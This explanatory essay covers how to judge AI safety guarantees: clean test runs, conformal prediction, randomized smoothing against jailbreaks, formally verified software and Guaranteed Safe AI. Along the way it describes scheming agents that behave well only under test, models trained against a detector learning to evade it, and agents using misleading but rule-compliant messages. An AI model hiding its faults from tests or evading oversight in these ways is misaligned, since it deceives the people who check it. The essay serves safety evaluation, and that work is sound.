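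Many small shifts can still add up to a large one. The essay answers this objection by saying that no extreme shift remains, because the effort available for oversight grows along with the systems being overseen. That answer works only if the overseers notice failures. If each step independently has a 98% chance of preserving whatever made the previous system safe, the chance that it survives is 82% after ten steps and 36% after fifty. Overseers can avoid most of that decline if they can see a failure and go back a step, but a hidden failure passes to the next generation of systems, which may be better at hiding it.

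*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that the important failures will be hidden. It compares the problem to building a new type of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea, with only a lake to test it on. The builder will soon fix the leaks and the drag. After that, tests on the lake will reveal nothing more, and the ship's survival will depend on how well the builder has worked out the effects of salt, wear and large waves. In the essay, the storm corresponds to an AI system that has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. The system changes gradually, but the essay predicts that tests will stop finding problems long before the problems are gone. Training makes this worse, because adding examples of a visible fault to the training data may teach the system to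 pass the test without removing the cause.

The essay concludes that gradual testing is almost certain to fail, but its ship analogy does not support so strong a claim. As the essay says, a careful shipbuilder succeeds by testing components and making conservative guesses about the sea. The pessimism comes from the author's attempts to list flaws that would pass every test and emerge later. The author admits that this exercise could exaggerate the risk, since it rewards inventing unlikely flaws. The exercise still shows that a developer should have to explain how conditions at the end of the process will differ from those in the tests, and why the safety measures will survive the difference.

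Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a process called Bumpers, in which they look for warning signs of misalignment and return to an earlier stage of the work when they find any. They hope that the signs will stop after a few rounds and that the resulting model will then very likely be aligned, though they say they are not certain of this. The ship argument concerns the inference from the signs stopping to the model being aligned. As a partial safeguard, Carlsmith suggests using a detector of bad behaviour only to decide whether to start again. Training a model against the detector is quite likely to teach it to evade detection, which is much less likely, though still possible, under Carlsmith's approach.

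He also recommends that developers raise a system's abilities while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and only then give it new options. The company could do the same by running the successor model for a month under the old permissions before letting it execute its own programs. If something went wrong after that, the staff would at least have a good idea which change was responsible.

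People also rely on predictions about untested situations all the time, sometimes with good reason. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that has to learn not to press a button for extra computing power, even though the power would help with almost any task. Its developers aren't allowed to test it on fans of the Miami Dolphins football team, but they could leave fans of several other teams out of training and check that the AI doesn't press the button when it first meets them. If it doesn't, it probably won't press it with Dolphins fans either, provided it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

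The company could use this method for Osaka by leaving French, German and Korean invoices out of the agent's preparation, then testing how the agent handles each language when it first sees it. But Carlsmith points out that the change from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change that people can rehearse. One language is a fair stand-in for another, but it is much harder to say whether an agent that turns down a small chance to cheat would also turn down a chance at lasting power, and no rehearsal on safe inputs can settle that.

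### One cause can create the danger and break the assumption

A guarantee often depends on a safeguard, and the event that makes the safeguard necessary may also disable it. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely on securities backed by American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) traces part of the bank's misjudgement to its insurance. UBS had insured some of these securities with specialist insurers, whose soundness it judged mainly by its own ratings. But an insurer that has promised to cover losses on securities becomes weaker as they fall, so the protection was least reliable when UBS needed it. Bankers call this "wrong-way" risk, and UBS had not taken it into account.

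UBS had also assumed that it could sell one group of highly rated securities within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't do so in the falling market, and it wrote down $1.99 billion on the reserves it kept as a source of ready cash. Value at risk had the same weakness. IFLR's *PRIMER* on bank regulation explains that the measure assumed a bank could sell a position within a set period.

In the 1960s, the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan based its tsunami protection on an assumed wave height of about 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The operator, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres flooded the site, where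 the main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. The flooding disabled nearly all the generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

Suppose a planner had put the yearly chance of losing outside power at 1 in 100, and the chance that the generators fail at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, but only if the two failures are independent. At Fukushima one earthquake caused both. People within TEPCO also knew about the exclusion. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a large earthquake off that stretch of coast could send water to 15.7 metres. Managers asked for further study of the method and had not raised the plant's defences by 2011.

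In two rows of the company's table, the cause of the harm also makes the test results unreliable. A successor model's ability to write programs would let it pay every invoice twice, and also makes the old test records a poor guide to its behavior. A scheming agent's hidden aim would lead it to empty an account, and is also why it behaves well under test.

### Attackers, and others who end up in the gap

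A fraudster will look for the cases a guarantee excludes. If the company discloses that it never tested handwritten invoices, or that staff check only payments above $10,000, it should expect fraudulent invoices that are handwritten or just under that limit. Keeping the exclusions secret would help only until someone found them by trial and error.

A system can search for gaps in its rules without malice. Carlsmith discusses what AI researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which developers forbid certain methods to a system that pursues a goal very effectively, and the system may then find another method that is just as harmful but breaks no rules. Suppose the company tells its agent to cut late-payment charges and forbids it to lie to suppliers. The agent might send true but misleading messages, which nobody thought to forbid or test. Carlsmith considers the problem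 most serious when a system has many harmful routes open to it, so a company can reduce the problem by removing permissions as well as by adding rules.

Honest employees can also build up large positions in what a risk measure leaves out. Before the crisis, UBS kept about $50 billion of the top slices of the mortgage securities it packaged. These slices had the highest credit rating, and the bank treated them as adding nothing to its value at risk, so they disappeared from key internal risk reports. Positions that the bank regarded as hedged also dropped out of the totals that senior managers saw, even when the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Because the securities paid little, the business was worth doing only on a large scale, and most business lines had no limit on the amounts. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the people responsible for risk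 control had knowingly ignored the danger.

### A narrower claim can carry a better headline

An author can make a figure look stronger by excluding the hard cases. If the company's 30,000 tests had included 300 attempted frauds, and the agent had fallen for six of them but nothing else had gone wrong, the 95% limit on the rate of harm across all the tests would be about 4 in 10,000. If the company left out the frauds and wrote "for honest suppliers", the limit would fall to about 1 in 10,000. Both statements would be true of the same agent, but the second would look four times as good on a website, and its condition is the part a salesman would be most likely to leave out.

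It is hard to know how often authors do this on purpose, because documents seldom record why a condition is there. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that its headline was broader than the argument supporting it, but that could be loose drafting. People at UBS rejected harsher settings for the bank's risk models as unrealistic, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission reports that traders who wanted quick approvals put daily pressure on risk control staff. Neither fact shows that anyone set out to deceive. An author who finds the hard cases implausible, and whose colleagues are keen to launch, can sincerely choose a scope that makes the guarantee look better.

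A reader can check for this by finding out when the company added the exclusion. If it limited its claim to honest suppliers before testing began, the limit probably reflects what it was able to test. If it added the limit after the six failures, the reader should ask for the figure without it.

### Why failures outside the scope prove less than they seem to

When a safety guarantee works, any remaining failures must fall outside its scope. Investigators often find that an accident happened outside the scope of some guarantee, but that alone doesn't show the guarantee was worthless.

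Suppose that before testing began, the company's agent made 238 harmful payments a year, 200 in ordinary tasks and 38 in cases that the guarantee now excludes. Through testing, the company finds and fixes the faults behind most of the ordinary errors. The next year, the agent makes 2 harmful payments in ordinary tasks and again 38 in excluded cases. Total harmful payments have fallen by 83%, even though the share from excluded cases has risen from 16% to 95%. If the company had removed every ordinary error, that share would have been 100%.

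Inquiries are also selective, because people investigate the plant that melted down and pay less attention to one whose assumed tsunami height was generous enough. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres reached it. Its main buildings stood just under 14 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. Comparing the two plants shows that the choice of design height mattered enormously, whereas someone who studied only Fukushima might conclude that design heights for tsunamis are useless.

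The study of the five US banks is stronger evidence because O'Brien and Szerszen looked at every trading day in the period, not only the disastrous ones. Value at risk allows for some losses beyond the threshold, so such losses are not failures of the guarantee in themselves. If its assumptions had held throughout, they would have occurred at about the same rate in calm markets and in the crisis. Instead they were almost absent in the calm years and common in the crisis. The researchers' selection of cases cannot explain this difference, which shows that the banks' thresholds failed when losses mattered most.

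To judge whether a guarantee has helped, a reader needs to know what would have happened without it. The number of harmful events inside the scope should have fallen, or at least stayed within the promised limit. The number outside the scope matters too, because a guarantee can make things worse there if people relax. UBS was confident in its risk controls, and it added to its holdings of the most damaging securities in the second quarter of 2007. In the invoice case, the company can watch for the same effect by counting how many unusual invoices its staff check by hand in the months before and after it publishes the figure.

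## Judging guarantees that assume familiar or bounded inputs

Some guarantees hold only for inputs that resemble earlier ones or stay close to a known one. The company's figure of 1 in 10,000 is an example. Common examples in machine learning are conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate, and certified robustness, which proves that no small change to an input can alter a system's answer. A reader should mainly check whether real inputs satisfy the guarantee's assumption, because the mathematics is rarely the weak point.

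### Clean test runs

The company's figure comes from the earlier calculation. If the chance p of harm on a test task were above 3/n, n independent tests would all be clean less than 5% of the time. To get the 3, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logs, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule's limit covers only test tasks. The company can apply it to the tasks the agent will do in use only if both sets of tasks have the same distribution, meaning each kind of task is equally common in both.

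Kaur points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that without such a link, a clean test run sets no limit on harm in use. Harm might occur only on a kind of task that is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all real work.

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. If a model gives no harmful answer to AdvBench's 520 prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts is below 1 in 174, with 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, which Kaur's sample did not represent. Passing all 520 prompts is also weak evidence about rare harms, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still do so about 59% of the time.

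A limit can be narrower still, covering only a single prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give a model the same prompt many times and apply the exact version of the rule to its answers. In one example, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, so a limit established at one setting may be false at another, even for the same prompt.

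Ordinary testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Developers can run many more tests in a simulator, but He and colleagues warn that differences between the simulator and the world may lead developers to underestimate the risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) notes that a system might also recognise a test by features that occur only in tests.

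### Checking whether tests resemble use

The simplest check is to sort both test tasks and real tasks into kinds and compare their frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting test results by how often each kind should occur in operation. If handwritten invoices were 1% of the company's tests but are 20% of its real work, they are 20 times as common in use as in the tests. As long as no other kind has a higher ratio, the overall rate of harm can be at most 20 times the rate in the tests, so the company's limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000.

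This correction assumes that the agent is as reliable on real handwritten invoices as on the ones in the tests. It also fails for kinds of task the company never tested, because there are no test results to scale up. Some safety arguments assume that such tasks never occur. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) sets the chance of use outside the intended scope at zero in its stop-sign example, provided the operator can ensure this. If 1% of the company's real tasks were of untested kinds and all of them could go wrong, its overall limit would be about 101 in 10,000.

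The reader should also find out how the company counted its tests. The rule of three assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. If the company restarted the count after every failure, even an agent with twice the permitted failure rate would eventually produce 30,000 clean tests in a row. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that stays valid however often the developer looks at the results. It limits the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. With recorded sessions of real coding agents, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to get this chance below 10%. The method can still be used when tests differ from use, but only if the developer knows the ratio of each task's frequency in use to its frequency in testing, and that ratio has an upper limit.

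Tests that partly resemble each other also count for less. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each task and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. If the company wrote ten versions of each task and ρ was 0.1, its 30,000 tests would count as about 15,800, and the limit would be roughly 1.9 in 10,000. Kaur calls the correction a first-order approximation. When an expert attacker adapts each of a hundred prompts to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the series as a single trial.

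### Conformal prediction

Suppose an accountant has checked how far the agent misread the amounts on 99 invoices. To use conformal prediction, the company sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say $4. When the agent reads $1,250 on the next invoice, the company reports a range of $1,246 to $1,254. Ranges made this way contain the true amount at least 95% of the time on average, however accurate the agent is. A less accurate agent gets wider ranges, so a buyer should ask how wide they are.

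The proof requires the 99 old invoices and the new one to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. For example, independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. If the invoices are exchangeable, the new invoice's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

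The 95% is an average over all invoices, so the guarantee can hold even if the range is wrong for every invoice that matters. Suppose 200 of the next 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, and the range is wrong for all of them and for 300 of the other 9,800. It still contains the right amount for 95% of all invoices, but coverage is 96.9% for honest invoices and 0% for fraudulent ones.

The company can check for this by measuring coverage separately for each group it worries about. It can also calibrate each group using only that group's errors. For 95% coverage, this takes at least 19 checked cases per group, because with fewer the method has to give an unlimited range. Separate calibration would work for handwriting, but it is less reliable for fraud, because next year's fraudsters may not behave like last year's.

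Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how far coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. The user gives each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If the target coverage is 1 − α, then:

coverage ≥ (1 − α) − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and the distribution of the same sequence with past case i and the new case swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

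If the cases are independent and the new case's distribution is at distance δ from that of past case i, then dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ². With 99 past cases, all at the same distance and with full weight, a 95% target weakens as follows.

| Distance δ between past and new cases | Coverage that the bound still guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 91.1% |
| 0.1 | 76.2% |
| 0.3 | 44.5% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% |
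| 0.8 | None |

These worst cases are too pessimistic for this simple situation. If all the past invoices come from one distribution and only the new one differs, coverage can fall by at most δ, so at a distance of 0.1 it is still at least 85%. The formula is more useful when the past data have also changed over time. Suppose the company has 900 invoices from before a change of suppliers, at a distance of 0.5 from the new ones, and 99 from after it. With equal weights, the bound guarantees only 27.5% coverage. Giving each old invoice a weight of 0.01 raises the guarantee to 88.8%.

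Barber and colleagues tested weighting on records of electricity use in Australia. The standard method's coverage fell far below the 90% target for a substantial stretch of time, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it. Their paper also has a tighter version of the bound that depends only on how the errors change, so a new invoice layout that the agent reads just as well would not weaken it.

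Nobody knows δ for the next invoice. The company can compare recent errors with older ones, but that only detects changes that have already happened. An attacker who designs an invoice to be misread may produce one at a distance close to 1, where the bound guarantees nothing.

### Certified robustness by randomized smoothing

An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image classifier gives a different answer. Randomized smoothing is a defence against this that comes with a proof. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In the standard version, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has a probability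 of at least p_A among the noisy copies, and every other class at most p_B, the answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

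The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't shift far. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable stays below x. In the example, the winner's 90% falls to 75% at r = 0.3, 50% at 0.64 and 24% at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would switch its answer. The vote shares alone aren't enough to tell whether the real classifier would do so.

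The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. With values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 lets one value change by 64% of its range if the others stay fixed. But if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps that image files normally use.

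A natural change in the scene affects nearly every pixel at once. If the sun comes out and raises every value by 5% of the full range, the picture moves by about 19, which is 30 times the radius. Dusk, rain or a small turn of the camera can move it further. The classifier may still classify the scene correctly after any of these changes, but the certificate is no evidence that it will. An engineer can see the problem by photographing the same scene twice, a minute apart, and calculating the distance between the pictures.

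A certificate shows that the classifier's answer for one picture is stable, but that answer may still be wrong. A classifier that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have a large certified radius. Reports therefore often give the share of test pictures on which the answer is both correct and certified. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

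### What researchers have certified for large models

Smoothing carries over fairly directly to models that take a picture along with text. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests with a picture that an attacker could alter. A second model labelled each answer harmful or harmless, and the majority label decided the result. The average radius was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. For at least one request the method could certify nothing, because most of the answers were harmful. The text of each request stayed fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords it.

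Text is harder because words are discrete. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for them. Researchers instead count how many words an attacker may change. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, randomly keep some words of a sentence, replace the others with similar ones, and take a vote over many versions. If there are two possible answers and the winner has a probability of at least p, their certificate covers d changed words as long as:

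p − γΔ > 0.5

Δ is the chance that at least one changed word is among those kept, and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the replacement step is. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, the method keeps six, and p is 0.95. The certificate covers one changed word if γ = 1 and five if γ = 0.5, even though the votes are the same. A reader should therefore ask how γ was chosen. The method also removes less informative words before it starts, so the certificate applies to the shortened text, not to what the user typed.

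Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify models against simultaneous changes to pictures and text. They tested LLaVAGuard, a safety filter, on 400 pairs of a picture and a text that were unsafe only in combination. On the 100 pairs that at least one method could certify, their certificates covered an average of about three added tokens (words or parts of words), or a picture change of 3.76 alongside one added token. With five added tokens, they could certify almost nothing. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to a third of a token.

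The radii of 3.76 and 0.64 are not directly comparable because they come from different voting rules. The filter blocks an input if it judges more than about 1 in 22,000 noisy copies unsafe. With σ = 1 and half the copies judged unsafe, this rule gives a radius of 3.9, while a majority rule would give zero. Certified radii are comparable only when the noise and the voting threshold are the same. A very sensitive threshold can also lead a filter to block harmless inputs.

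In a conversation, an attacker can try again after every answer. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, note that if each turn is safe with a certified probability of 95%, multiplying the probabilities gives a guarantee of only 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty. They get higher figures by assuming that a model well clear of unsafe behaviour tends to stay clear from one turn to the next. If the probability of staying clear is 98% per turn, the guarantee over ten turns is 82%. But they estimated that probability by sampling, and say the conditions they need to prove it often don't hold in practice.

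Liu and colleagues' proof covers only small edits to a reference message (five characters in the main experiments). It doesn't cover Crescendo, a known attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several ordinary-looking messages. They also ran Crescendo-style attacks on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models stayed safe more often than the certified minimum rates. Those results are evidence about those attacks on those older models, and the proof doesn't strengthen that evidence.

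### Guarantees that weaken and guarantees that stop

Some guarantees come with a formula for how they weaken as an assumption fails, while others stop applying. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces a guarantee that stops applying with one that weakens, for SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's responses. The original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. If real attacks sometimes survive, the certificate no longer applies. In tests, the attacks' success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop abruptly to zero. The new certificate assumes only that an attack with k or more changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

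Suppose the defence makes eleven copies and goes with the majority, and each copy independently has an 80% chance of damaging the attack enough. If damaged attacks never work, the defence succeeds at least 98.8% of the time. If they work one time in five, a case the original certificate doesn't cover, the defence still succeeds at least 83% of the time.

The other guarantees have similar pairs of versions.

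| Guarantee | Version that stops | Version that weakens | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test run | Tests and use share a distribution | The limit grows in proportion to the largest mismatch | How much more common each kind of task is in use |
| Conformal prediction | Past and new cases are exchangeable | Coverage falls with the distance between them | How far the errors have changed |
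| Randomized smoothing | The change is smaller than R | The winner's worst-case probability falls with the size of the change | The size of the change |
| SmoothLLM | Damaged attacks never work | The defence's success rate falls as ε rises | How often damaged attacks work |

A reader who has only the all-or-nothing version of a guarantee can ask for the other version or work it out from the formulas above. The other version is useful only if someone can measure the quantity in the last column. An all-or-nothing guarantee can be the better choice when software can enforce its assumption. For example, if a proof holds only for messages of up to 500 characters, a program can reject anything longer.

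Formulas of this kind are most useful against slow, measurable drift. The company could count its handwritten invoices every month, raise its published limit as their share grows, and have a person handle any kind of invoice it has never tested. The formulas help much less against fraud. A fraudster can send invoices of a kind missing from the tests, unlike any past case, and changed by far more than a certified radius. The agent could fail on every one of them without violating any of these bounds.

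## Judging proofs that assume a correct model of the world

A mathematical proof can cover every input a system might receive, including any that an attacker chooses, which testing cannot do. But the proof holds for the real system only if its model of that system is right, so a reader needs to know what the model contains, what it leaves out, and who has checked it against reality. Software engineers have the most experience with this problem, because they have been proving programs correct for decades.

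### What a verified operating system assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Its developers have proved, with a proof checker, that its C code does what a formal specification describes. On some processors they have also verified the binary code, so a user doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced it. The proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Further proofs cover security, including whether secrets can leak. According to seL4's own description, not every property is available on every platform and configuration, so a buyer has to check the exact version.

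In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers list what they take for granted. The main items are:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's memory caches correctly.
- No device that can write to memory directly, as many network cards can, overwrites the kernel.
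- For the secrecy proof, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers say that the last assumption is false. Their model leaves out timing, so a program might work out a secret from how long the kernel takes to respond. The secrecy proof holds only for the channels in the model. The developers also warn that, in the part of the proof about the kernel's own use of memory, the proof checker can't check whether they have listed all the necessary conditions.

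The developers regard a list of the proof's assumptions as an advantage, and they have a point. A sceptic can check a few small, specific claims instead of reading many thousands of lines of code. For example, a buyer can ask whether anyone has verified the driver for a network card that writes directly to memory, which the developers say is necessary for the proof to still apply.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

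Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, and the proofs concern how the copies stay consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, and wrote software that simulates network and disk faults, such as delivering a message twice or writing only part of a file. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They reported the bugs to the developers, who confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

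They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocols for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one |
| The verification tools | 3 | Incompatible software libraries could lead IronFleet's tool to accept incorrect programs |
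| The specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. One of those crashes was in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When one copy of the data fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code that listed the missing requests ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not model.

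IronFleet's specification bug is the most instructive for a buyer. The program ignored repeated requests, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to switch this off. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that the property they set out to prove did not include ignoring repeats. They were entitled to define it that way, but a bank would have been wrong to take "verified" to mean that one withdrawal request could never be paid out twice.

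The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so verification probably made these protocols much more reliable. The other bugs they found were mostly where verified code meets unverified components, often within a few hundred lines. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its shim layer, the code that connects verified code to the operating system.

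Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified software fails, and the researchers may have missed faults in parts they studied less, such as the operating system. But the study gives a good idea of where to look. The researchers' testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs by concentrating on the edges of the verified code and leaving the code itself alone. A buyer can also ask the developer to break the program on purpose, as the researchers did with their seven-line change, and see whether verification fails.

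### Guaranteed Safe AI

IronFleet's surroundings are a network and some other computers. An AI system's surroundings may include roads, patients or the climate, and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would extend proofs to those as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led in drafting, describes an arrangement that works roughly like this:

1. People build a world model that predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. They may write it by hand, or have a machine learn it and experts audit it.
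2. They write a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, for instance a maximum probability of injuring someone. Ideally, society decides on the acceptable risk collectively.
3. The AI proposes an output, such as a plan or a piece of control software.
4. A verifier looks for a certificate that the output meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.
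5. The output takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

The world model is necessary because without one, a verifier can only compare the AI's outputs with its inputs. It could confirm that a prescribed dose is below the maximum, but not that the patient will be unharmed.

The AI can remain a black box. If the certificate is sound, it doesn't matter whether the AI is honest, so in principle this approach can cover a scheming system, which ordinary testing can't. But the certificate is valid only relative to the world model. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

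Suppose a controller takes one step per second and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guarantee then falls to 37% over 10,000 steps, or just under three hours. A 99% guarantee over the same period would require an ε of about one in a million. The true probability of safety may be higher, since many wrong predictions do no harm. The verifier doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from the model's past errors, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the future resembles the past.

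### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, thinks the assumption of a correct world model is the central problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he tells advocates of formal verification that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince him that the model is close enough to the real world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about why it would or wouldn't. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

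Other critics add that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics or biology. When engineers verify a Mars lander's software, they prove that certain bugs won't make the program fail, but they don't prove that the craft will land. The critics also argue that the most frightening threats are the hardest to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that verifies whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone, a modeller would have to simulate a human body for years, starting from detailed measurements that nobody can make. Hatfield-Dodds says a similar proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

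Defenders reply that a model can over-approximate reality instead of matching it exactly, which means it allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. A proof that holds for all of those possibilities also holds for the real one. For viruses, some defenders propose asking only whether any of the viral proteins could get the virus into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation usually rules out some harmless things. It would miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as coding for a toxin, so the approach would need a narrow specification as well as a cautious model.

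A second reply is that software can compare the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler, trusted backup takes over and puts the system into a safe state.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. seL4's list shows how useful explicit assumptions can be. But relying on them in a proof helps only if they are easier to check than the thing being proved safe. With seL4, people can check a short list of conditions instead of thousands of lines of code. A model of the world economy might be far harder to check than the decision it is supposed to certify.

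The paper also argues, more boldly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to build an accurate model of it. This argument seems weak because an attacker has to predict only one route to success, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. An AI's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model that they can read and audit.

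### A warehouse robot and a persuasive chatbot

How well the defenders' replies work depends on what the AI does. One example is a warehouse robot that must never be moving when it touches a person. In its world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, reacts within half a second, and then slows by at least 1 metre per second every second. People in the model can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Nobody has to predict where people will go, because the proof covers the worst case, in which someone walks straight at the robot until it stops.

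| Situation | Robot travels | Person travels | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3 m | 5 m | 8 m |
| Wet floor, brakes half as effective | 5 m | 9 m | 14 m |
| Wet floor, robot limited to 1 metre per second | 1.5 m | 5 m | 6.5 m |
| Dry floor, person running at 5 metres per second | 3 m | 12.5 m | 15.5 m |

If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 8 metres, it meets the specification as long as the model is right. A wet floor makes the model wrong, but the robot can measure how quickly it slows down and compare that with the assumed figure. If it then limits its speed to 1 metre per second, it needs only 6.5 metres, and the guarantee holds again. So both replies work here, and an engineer can check every number with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

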